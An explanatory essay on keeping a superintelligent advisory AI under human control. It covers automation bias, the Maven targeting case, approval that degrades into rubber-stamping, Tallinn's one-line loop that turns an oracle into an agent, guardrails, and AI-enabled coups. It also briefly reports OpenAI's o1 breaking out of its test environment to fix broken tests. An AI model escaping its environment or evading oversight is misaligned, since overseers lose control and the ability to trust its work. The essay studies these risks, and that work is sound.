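People might be right to follow the ranking. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The usual measure of effect size is Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

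| What the combination of people and AI is compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Whichever did better alone, decisions | −0.27 |
| Whichever did better alone, creating content | +0.19 |
| People alone, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Results were more promising for content creation, but few of the experiments covered it and the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The clearest gains came where people alone outperformed the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at the task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

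Arithmetic explains much of the loss. Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person working alone gets 70 right. If the person replaces 20 of the machine's answers without knowing which are wrong, the pair can expect 72 correct answers from the 80 that remain and 14 from the 20 replacements. Their total of 86 is higher than the person's score but lower than the machine's. The person helps only by overruling the machine more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

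A superintelligent oracle belongs in the last row of the table, so a minister who adjusts its forecasts would probably make them worse. But these experiments mostly had correct answers that the researchers knew. If the minister rejects the gene drive because she gives more weight to the neighbours, that would count as an error only if somebody had declared the ranking score correct. The experiments are therefore evidence against letting her adjust the 81% forecast, but much weaker evidence on whether she should decide how to act on it.

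Studies of more recent language models have had mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual resources. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference, with a median score of 76% for the doctors who had it and 74% for those who didn't. GPT-4 working alone scored about 92%.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more successful arrangement. Researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because the two make systematically different errors. Unlike in Goh's study, the people and models each gave a diagnosis and the researchers combined them, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe the machine. Combining forecasts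 this way could work for the ministry as long as its experts sometimes know things the oracle doesn't. With a superintelligence, those might only be local facts, such as whether a district's clinics have stopped sending in their records.

### Doctors who get used to help

Medicine also has some of the best evidence on automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

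If the ministry's reviewers caught harmful plans at those rates, the earlier veto formula would give a 2.8% chance of picking a harmful plan with experienced reviewers and 4.1% with inexperienced ones, compared with 5% if nobody checked. This comparison overstates how well the ministry would do, because radiologists have years of practice and can examine the whole image themselves, whereas a minister reading simulated outcomes has little except the machine's own account.

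Long use may also weaken the skills people need for checking. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. The study included only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after.

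The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be quite small or nearly twice the measured one. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the drop and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause.

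The study was observational, so something else may also have changed, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. The evidence on skill is also mixed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors who used similar software appeared to learn from it.

Learning of that kind depends on feedback. A doctor sees the software highlight a growth, looks again, and gets a laboratory result within days or weeks. Officials who use an oracle for ten-year plans would rarely find out whether they were right to trust it. If they also stopped making their own forecasts, after a decade the ministry might have nobody who could notice that the case counts leave out a border region. While the oracle was reliable, losing this skill would do little harm, and officials would have little reason to maintain it.

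### Persuasion

The machines described so far only display their output. A minister who doesn't understand a forecast will want to ask questions, and a system that answers in conversation can influence her far more than a table can.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025, *Science*) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. People gave their opinion on one of 707 political issues, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and gave their opinion again. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the person and making the model larger had smaller effects. The models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

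One of the training methods was best-of-n, in which a reward model picked the reply most likely to persuade at each turn. Developers can already train a model this way, and the model becomes less truthful, so the earlier worry about rewarding convincing explanations is realistic.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, found similar influence in real election campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

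Neither experiment shows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. The small effect of model size is mildly comforting, but all the models were weaker than today's, and we can infer little from their range of sizes about systems that would do their own research into persuasion. The models were also instructed to persuade, whereas an honest oracle wouldn't try to. Still, people can follow a machine that makes no argument, as they did in the 2026 experiment where a fixed prediction changed how many boxes they took.

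### Maven and the war on Iran

Military targeting is the most consequential current case of people deciding on a machine's proposals. The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by the United States in the first 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes.

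Maven works much like the oracle's cycle. As Klare describes it, the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. It can list possible targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and suggest which unit should attack each one, by what route and with which weapons. An officer then chooses by clicking on a screen. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

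Maven has also greatly reduced the work of planning strikes. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, his figures imply that the work per strike fell from four hours to 14.4 seconds. Sankar denied that AI picks the targets and described targeting as a process.

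It is tempting to work out how long people spent checking each target. A day has 1,440 minutes, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours comes to

`1,440 / 1,000 = 1.44 minutes, or about 86 seconds per target`

This is only the average gap between strikes. Many teams can review targets at the same time, and if 100 teams had handled ten each, every target could have had 144 minutes. Much of the checking also happens before the first missile is fired. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that the military had compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, and that reviewers would normally recheck each one 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Sankar's 14.4 seconds covers the planner's work and leaves out lawyers, analysts and commanders, so it isn't review time either. The real review times are not public.

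### The school in Minab

One of the targets on the first day was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

The school's site had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and American databases still listed it as one. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst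 had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a tool that, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, was not connected to the official target database.

People disagree about how much AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and argued that AI probably wouldn't have made the same mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. The officials in Bloomberg's September report said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag old or contradictory records, although it isn't clear why.

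These accounts are compatible. People created the bad record and failed to correct it, and some of them may then have checked it less carefully because they thought the software was checking. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may well be true, but it means the users and the company each expected the other to catch a stale record. The same gap in responsibility can open between the oracle's developers and the minister.

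Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike, and that the use didn't violate the company's policies because a human makes the final decision. Stan reports that the Pentagon has since replaced Claude with models from other companies.

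Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone did an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. Nobody has published how long reviewers looked at the site, how highly Maven ranked it, or whether Claude handled any of the relevant documents. President Trump initially blamed Iran, but a United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target.

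The case is better evidence about institutions than about superintelligence. Maven wasn't superintelligent, and a more capable system with access to the school's website might have prevented the strike. But the case shows that a human decision can lose its value while remaining formally in place, and that applies to an oracle too. Torpey reports that the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

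Speed also makes such mistakes more harmful by leaving less time to learn from them. Suppose one record in 200 is wrong and reviewers catch none of the errors. At 50 strikes a day, the military would hit a wrong target about once every four days, which gives it some time to learn from the first. At 1,000 strikes a day, it would hit about five on the first day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one will check the answer afterwards. The ministry has plenty of time to choose but might wait years for its first clear result.

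The war also raises doubts about what Maven's lists measure. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that such systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but leave open whether more strikes lead to victory. In July, the head of Central Command reportedly said that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November, and better choices from the list wouldn't have fixed that.

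### Remedies that researchers have tested

Some changes to the display reduce people's reliance on a machine, and the simplest is a warning. In the 2018 search experiments, an alert that the results were biased cut the shift in preferences from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the shift. Epstein and colleagues compare this alternation to an equal-time rule for broadcasters.

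The ministry could do something similar by showing its eight plans in a random order that differs for each reader, and hiding the scores until everyone has read all eight. This takes little effort and removes any effect of position, but the forecasts and the selection of plans would still influence readers as much as before. A warning would also be harder to write, because the search engine's designers knew which way their results leaned, while nobody at the ministry may know that about the oracle.

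Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. In some versions, people had to record their own choice first, wait for the advice to appear, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. People least liked the designs that helped them most, so busy staff who can choose their own software would probably avoid them.

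Recording a judgement first can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. If the AI is usually right, recording a judgement first could easily do more harm than good.

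With a superintelligent oracle, the written record may be most useful for showing where the ministry's experts and the oracle disagree. If the experts write down their own forecasts before opening the list, the ministry can later investigate the differences. Writing forecasts also keeps the experts in practice. They can learn from the gap between their 50% and the oracle's 74% without replacing the oracle's figure with their own.

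Showing that models disagree has had mixed results too. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) gave people a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation. When the second opinion was always shown, people relied less on bad recommendations but also less on good ones, whether it supposedly came from another person or another model. Letting people decide when to ask for a colleague's opinion worked better in some cases. Two models also tend to disagree only when at least one of them is right, so a second oracle trained on the same case counts wouldn't reveal the missing border region.

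None of these experiments involved an adviser far more capable than its users. They measured success by whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, which requires some ability to tell the two apart. A 30-day delay can change the minister's decision only if she can use the time to apply what she knows or to commission a check that doesn't depend on the oracle.

### What European law requires

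Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, the article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

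These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Colonoscopy software would probably come under the later date.

The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 wouldn't cover a European version of Maven. It might not cover the ministry's oracle either, even in an EU country, because advice on national disease strategy doesn't clearly fall within any of the listed uses. Where the article applies, it requires overseers to be able to notice and reject a bad recommendation, but sets no minimum for how often they must succeed.

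## Would the system stay advisory?

A rule like Article 14 helps only while a person stands between a system's output and its effects, and removing that person takes very little code. Tallinn raised this problem in Karnofsky and Tallinn's emails of 2011. He accepted that an oracle might be able to improve itself and, for whatever reason, not do so, but he thought this would be unstable. Someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that asks for the best action, carries it out and asks again. In the style of Karnofsky's sketch, that takes about one line:

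`while (true) { execute(oracle($goal, latest_data())); }`

Tallinn imagined a loop that repeatedly queries an oracle for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oracle still only answers questions, but together with the loop it selects outputs for their effects on the world, so the combination is an agent.

Karnofsky replied that connecting a car to Google Maps would be "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He expected developers to ask an oracle for ideas, including ways to improve its own code, and to consider them before acting. He later agreed that a loop would probably turn the program into a genie or a sovereign, though a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person.

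Tallinn also asked what would happen if several groups had such systems, since each would have a strong reason to improve its system's predictions, sabotage its rivals, and cut the time its system spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed but didn't think it mattered much, because the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win. His agreement is a large concession, because the time spent waiting for people includes the time they take to choose.

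The comparison with cars is weaker now that Waymo, a sister company of Google, sells rides in cars with no driver. The ministry could also hand over decisions for sensible reasons. It might let the oracle reorder nets for clinics that are running low, because approving those orders is tedious, and then let it move spray teams after heavy rain. After a few years of such changes, most of the campaign could be running without human decisions.

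This might even rank first on the option list. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan makes the most of its owner's resources, including the AI itself. Suppose daily adjustments by the oracle would raise the nationwide package's chance of success from 74% to 85% at the same cost. Once the minister had ruled out the gene drive, the plan to put the oracle in charge would top the list with 66 points.

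### Why agents might replace tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, gives two reasons to expect this drift. One is economic. People want results, and advice is only a step towards them. Waiting for a person to choose also slows the system down. By Amdahl's law, the time taken by the rest of a process limits how much speeding up one part can help. If people account for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed.

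Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players contributed by picking among the computer's suggestions, much as the minister does. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. People now mainly prepare openings.

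YouTube made a similar change when it replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained on the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the lead researcher as calling this the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". The researcher also said the new system could lead users towards a different state, which is what the designers of an oracle want to avoid.

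This argument is much weaker for the minister's decision. If she takes two weeks to choose a ten-year plan, replacing her with software would speed up the campaign by less than half a per cent. The pressure to replace people falls on the thousands of smaller decisions that follow.

Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn and think. An agent can always choose to only answer, so given enough training it should match any tool and sometimes beat it. Choosing its own data can also make it learn much faster. Suppose the ministry wants to find the altitude above which malaria stops spreading, somewhere within a range of 1,024 metres, and each survey gives a clear answer. A system that picks the survey sites can halve the range each time and get within a metre after ten surveys. With sites at random altitudes, it would need about 2,000 surveys.

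Gwern also cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) adds that an agentic oracle can use fewer resources than a passive one with the same knowledge, because it can keep track of its own work. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of notes. If the user must resend all the notes at every step, the oracle reads about 5 million tokens instead of 100,000.

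Events since 2016 have given Gwern's argument mixed support. Language models gained much of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting on anything, which counts against it. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make the models better at long tasks, which supports it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Genewein and colleagues suggest that to go beyond human concepts, AI systems may have to check new ones against the physical world, at the speed of real experiments.

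But little of this requires taking decisions away from people. The oracle can request ten surveys for the ministry's staff to carry out, and a program can play Go against itself without any power to act outside the game. Gwern's second argument is a good reason to let a system choose what to compute and which data to request, but a much weaker reason to let it run the malaria campaign.

### The cost of review

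The ministry's campaign covers 50 districts for ten years. If the oracle suggests 20 changes a year in each district, somebody has to review 10,000 decisions over the decade. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. That is about a quarter of one official's job for the length of the campaign, which the ministry could easily afford. But if an agent made the same 10,000 decisions in a day, reviewing them that day would take 625 people working eight hours each.

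Review can also cost more than it saves. A half-hour review at $50 an hour costs $25. If 5% of the decisions are harmful and the reviewer catches 60% of those, each review has a 3% chance of preventing harm. It pays for itself only if the average harmful decision would cost more than about $830, before counting any good decisions the reviewer rejects. A late box of test kits probably wouldn't cost that much, but a wrong change of drug could cost far more.

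The ministry could therefore divide the work roughly like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Restock a clinic's nets | Software, under a rule with a spending limit | Mistakes are small and staff can correct them |
| Move a spray team after rain | A district officer | The officer knows the roads and can respond the same day |
| Change the drug used nationwide | The minister | A mistake could affect every district and spread resistance |
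| Release a gene drive | The cabinet, after talks with the neighbours | Nobody could reverse it |

Grouping works best when the decisions are similar and reversible, and one mistake doesn't make the others worse. But it can hide problems that arise only from the combination. If all 50 districts switch to the same insecticide, mosquitoes may become resistant to it, even though each switch looks sensible on its own.

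Large groups also leave little time for each decision. If an official spends half an hour on each group of 100, the whole job takes only 50 hours, but each decision gets 18 seconds. At that pace, she is approving a summary of the orders. If the oracle wrote the summary, she is relying on its account of its own proposals and can't reject a bad order that it leaves out.

She could instead review a random sample in full. If 1% of the 10,000 decisions are harmful, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them and takes 150 hours to read. If only one decision is harmful, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults, but the ministry would still need to pick out potentially catastrophic decisions for separate review.

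Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests to take a single step but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. This suggests that people pay more attention to whole plans. But they may often reject a plan just because they want something else, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

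*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, describes a test in which Anthropic secretly replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it, while a separate AI classifier blocked 89%. About 17% of testers blocked the command at the start of a session, compared with 5% after more than 50 requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default reviewer on most of its plans. Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The post also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, still got 7% of new attacks past a strengthened classifier. Even so, asking a person to approve every one of many small steps seems to be a poor safeguard.

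### Agents in 2026

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Leading AI companies now sell their models as agents, and customers use them that way. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company lets the classifier approve Claude Code's steps.

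People haven't handed over every decision. Miller (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding* that users made about 70% of the planning decisions in those sessions, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier study in which experienced users approved more steps automatically but also interrupted more often. Both studies cover only one company's products. Software is also unusually easy to test and undo, so people may be slower to delegate in a health ministry.

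Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure to continue because, as AI takes over more cognitive work, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, which increases the incentive to automate those too. They also discuss the idea that economic and military competition favours whoever adopts powerful technologies, whether or not those technologies are good for people.

If the ministry followed the pattern in coding, the minister would choose the nationwide package and an agent would run it. In Bostrom's terms, the agent would be a genie that describes its plan and waits for permission. The minister would still make the most important decision, the one about the gene drive, but she could no longer stop each mistake before it had any effect.

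### An agent behind a guardrail

Even the developers of the Scientist AI are working on agents. The immediate goal of LawZero, a nonprofit developing the system, is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, says in *Introducing LawZero* that he also wants to explore how to build safe agents on top of the predictor.

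*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Before anything runs, the predictor estimates the likely benefits, the likely harms and how uncertain they are, and the scaffold can then block the patch. The ministry's agent could submit each drug order and spray schedule to the same kind of check, without a person reading the orders or schedules.

An oracle that fails this check can withhold its answer, but an agent needs something safe to do instead. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to supply a conservative default, which may be hard to find in the middle of a malaria campaign. If the agent has already treated half the districts and the guardrail blocks the next round, stopping could let malaria return among people who have lost their immunity.

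The number of actions is a bigger problem. Suppose the ministry will accept a total increase of 0.5 in the log-odds of some named harm. A single option list could use all of it, which would raise a 1% risk to about 1.6%. An agent that takes 10,000 actions can use an average of only 0.00005 per action, which would raise a 1% risk to 1.00005%. No predictor is likely to detect such a small difference reliably. The calculation also assumes that the increases can simply be added together, and Bengio and colleagues say developers would need to establish how the risks of separate actions combine. They suggest a running risk budget as one possible approach, but leave the details to future work.

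Only part of the original safety claim still holds when the predictor is used to check an agent's plans. The predictor may still have no goals of its own, and the bound on dangerous predictors may still apply to it. But the agent will carry out any bad plan the predictor misses, without needing a person to act on it as an oracle does. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) leaves such agents out of its safety case and describes them as a focus of LawZero's current research.

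An agent can also misuse an accurate forecast. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. A predictor gave the agent's next step a risk score of zero. The agent took this to mean that it had met all the procedural conditions, which a risk score can't establish, and went ahead with the step it had already chosen. This was a single case with a different predictor, but an agent could make the same mistake with an honest one.

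*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use an untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be just as intelligent. A possible answer is that a planner the ministry can't trust might still find better plans than the predictor, which isn't built to search for them.

### Is an advisory period still worth having?

Keeping the system advisory could be valuable even if it's only temporary. How long a developer can do so without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead and on how far review slows its progress. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and review makes its progress 20% slower than the rival's, the rival catches up after 30 months. If review makes it 50% slower, the rival catches up after 12. A developer could lengthen this period by reviewing only the most important decisions.

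Governments could also require systems to stay advisory. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, proposes something similar in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would use limits on computing power and stricter legal liability to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would encourage developers to build tools that people control. The ministry's oracle has two of those properties, generality and intelligence. It would also need a lot of computing power, so strict limits might rule it out even if it never acted.

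A law against agents would be hard to enforce because of Tallinn's loop. An inspector could examine the oracle and find only a predictor, while the line of code that executes its answers runs on a customer's computer. A company that hosts the model might notice the steady stream of questions, but nobody would see them if customers could download the model and run it themselves. Regulating the actions would be easier. For example, a law could require a named official to approve any release of engineered mosquitoes, whatever software proposed it.

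*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post, warns that restricting agents while promoting tools could backfire. Researchers would probably build agents anyway, and those agents could immediately use the excellent planning tools built in the meantime. The post therefore considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that influential agents arrive while the tools are still weak. The argument depends on the restrictions failing. If they held for ten years, people would have good advice throughout that time and longer to prepare.

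A national law would also put pressure on the country that passed it, because its rivals could still use agents. Genewein and colleagues call harmonised international standards an "elusive, perhaps unrealistic" target, although they think accidents or a public backlash could lead to a deliberate slowdown.

The most ambitious use of an advisory period would be to ask an honest oracle how to build a safe agent. In June 2011, Karnofsky suggested that a team with such a system could study the questions the Singularity Institute was working on and quickly get much further. Tallinn agreed this was possible but wanted a plausible account of how such a team would come to exist, since most of the AI developers he had spoken to weren't aware of the safety problems. LawZero now lists AI safety among the fields where it expects its predictor to help researchers, which weakens that objection.

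The answer would still be hard to check. Selection error would favour designs whose dangers the predictor had missed, and experts would have to judge those designs, although the researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed about much simpler proposals. But people would need to ask this question only a few times, so the 5,000 hours that the ministry would spend on 10,000 routine decisions could all go into examining one design.

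## Who gets to choose, and what could they do with the answers?

Careful checking helps only if the people who control the oracle want what is good for everyone else. Even an honest oracle that never acts and forecasts as well as anyone could hope would be as useful to a president who wants to rule for life as to a minister who wants to end malaria.

Karnofsky raised this problem on 13 May 2011, in the same email to Tallinn as the two-line sketch. The emails, which he and Tallinn published, show that he thought the program would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more that a person would use it to take control of the world than that someone might connect it to a machine with a goal like making paperclips. When he compared the program to Google Maps two days later, he imagined a user typing in the goal "become powerful".

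Tallinn agreed that somebody could use an oracle to take over the world, and that research into making AI friendly probably wouldn't help much by then. But he thought the user could easily destroy the world by accident, through a bug or an ambiguous question. The risk of such an accident is less of an obstacle to a takeover when the system displays simulated outcomes. Just as a minister can see that the mosquitoes will cross a border and add a constraint, a would-be dictator can see that a plan ends in civil war and ask for one that doesn't.

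### How advice concentrates power

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in *Thinking inside the box* that the first group to have an oracle would hold immense power. This could happen even if the group had no plan to seize power. For example, someone who wins 55% of even-money bets, and stakes a tenth of their money each time, will typically have about 150 times as much after 1,000 bets. Real markets would limit these gains, since other traders would notice and stop taking the bets. But the group could also use its forecasts in elections, lawsuits and negotiations, and ask the oracle how to stop anyone else from building one.

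*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help a small group seize a country. People who attempt coups have always needed help from soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse. AI could reduce that need in three ways: leaders could replace these people with obedient AI systems, somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or one group could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. An honest oracle that only advises can't replace soldiers and has no secret loyalties, but exclusive access to it would still be dangerous.

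Suppose a president needs 20 officers to cooperate in a coup, and each has a 10% chance of exposing the plot. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.9^20, or 12%. If the oracle's forecasts help the president pick officers who each have a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that it stays secret rises to 82%. If the plan needs five such officers instead of 20, that chance is 95%. The officers must still agree to take part, which is a good reason to keep the system advisory, but good advice makes their consent a much weaker safeguard.

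Readers of the paper have debated how much effort this danger deserves compared with the danger of AI taking over. If an AI takeover would destroy 100 units of value and a human takeover 10, a 20% chance of an AI takeover means an expected loss of 20. A human takeover that ended the race to build AI, and with it the risk of an AI takeover, would reduce the loss to 10. But the people who seized power would have to rely heavily on AI systems they couldn't easily supervise. If the risk stayed at 20%, the expected loss would be 28, so the argument for tolerating a coup depends on the coup making AI safer, which seems doubtful.

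### Answers that are dangerous in themselves

Some answers are dangerous even if the person who asked had good intentions. The ministry might ask what could make the nationwide package fail, and nobody would think to ban that question. But a good answer would name the few warehouses and suppliers that the campaign depends on, and anyone who wanted to sabotage the campaign could use the same list.

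AI companies faced a more serious version of this problem in 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

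Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

The December findings are much harder for outsiders to judge. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both assessments could be true if the weakness is serious but takes time to exploit. The public can't check because the companies haven't named the affected algorithms.

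It is also unclear how far the government tried to limit the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that some companies may not have paused. It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency has since pushed back on the reports of a pause and said it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

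*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green said that this is an unusually good time to find out which of the new public-key algorithms are weak, because the world is already replacing its older ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

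Suppose it takes 18 months to replace a weak algorithm everywhere. If a lab finds the weakness and warns people, a rival may steal the finding at once and have 18 months to use it. If the lab never looks, a rival may find the weakness alone, and people will again need 18 months to replace the algorithm. In that case, research is safer if rivals are more likely to find the weakness than to steal it. Goldwasser thinks they could well find it, while the worried officials fear theft. Better security makes theft less likely without delaying the warning, which is a reason to restrict access instead of pausing.

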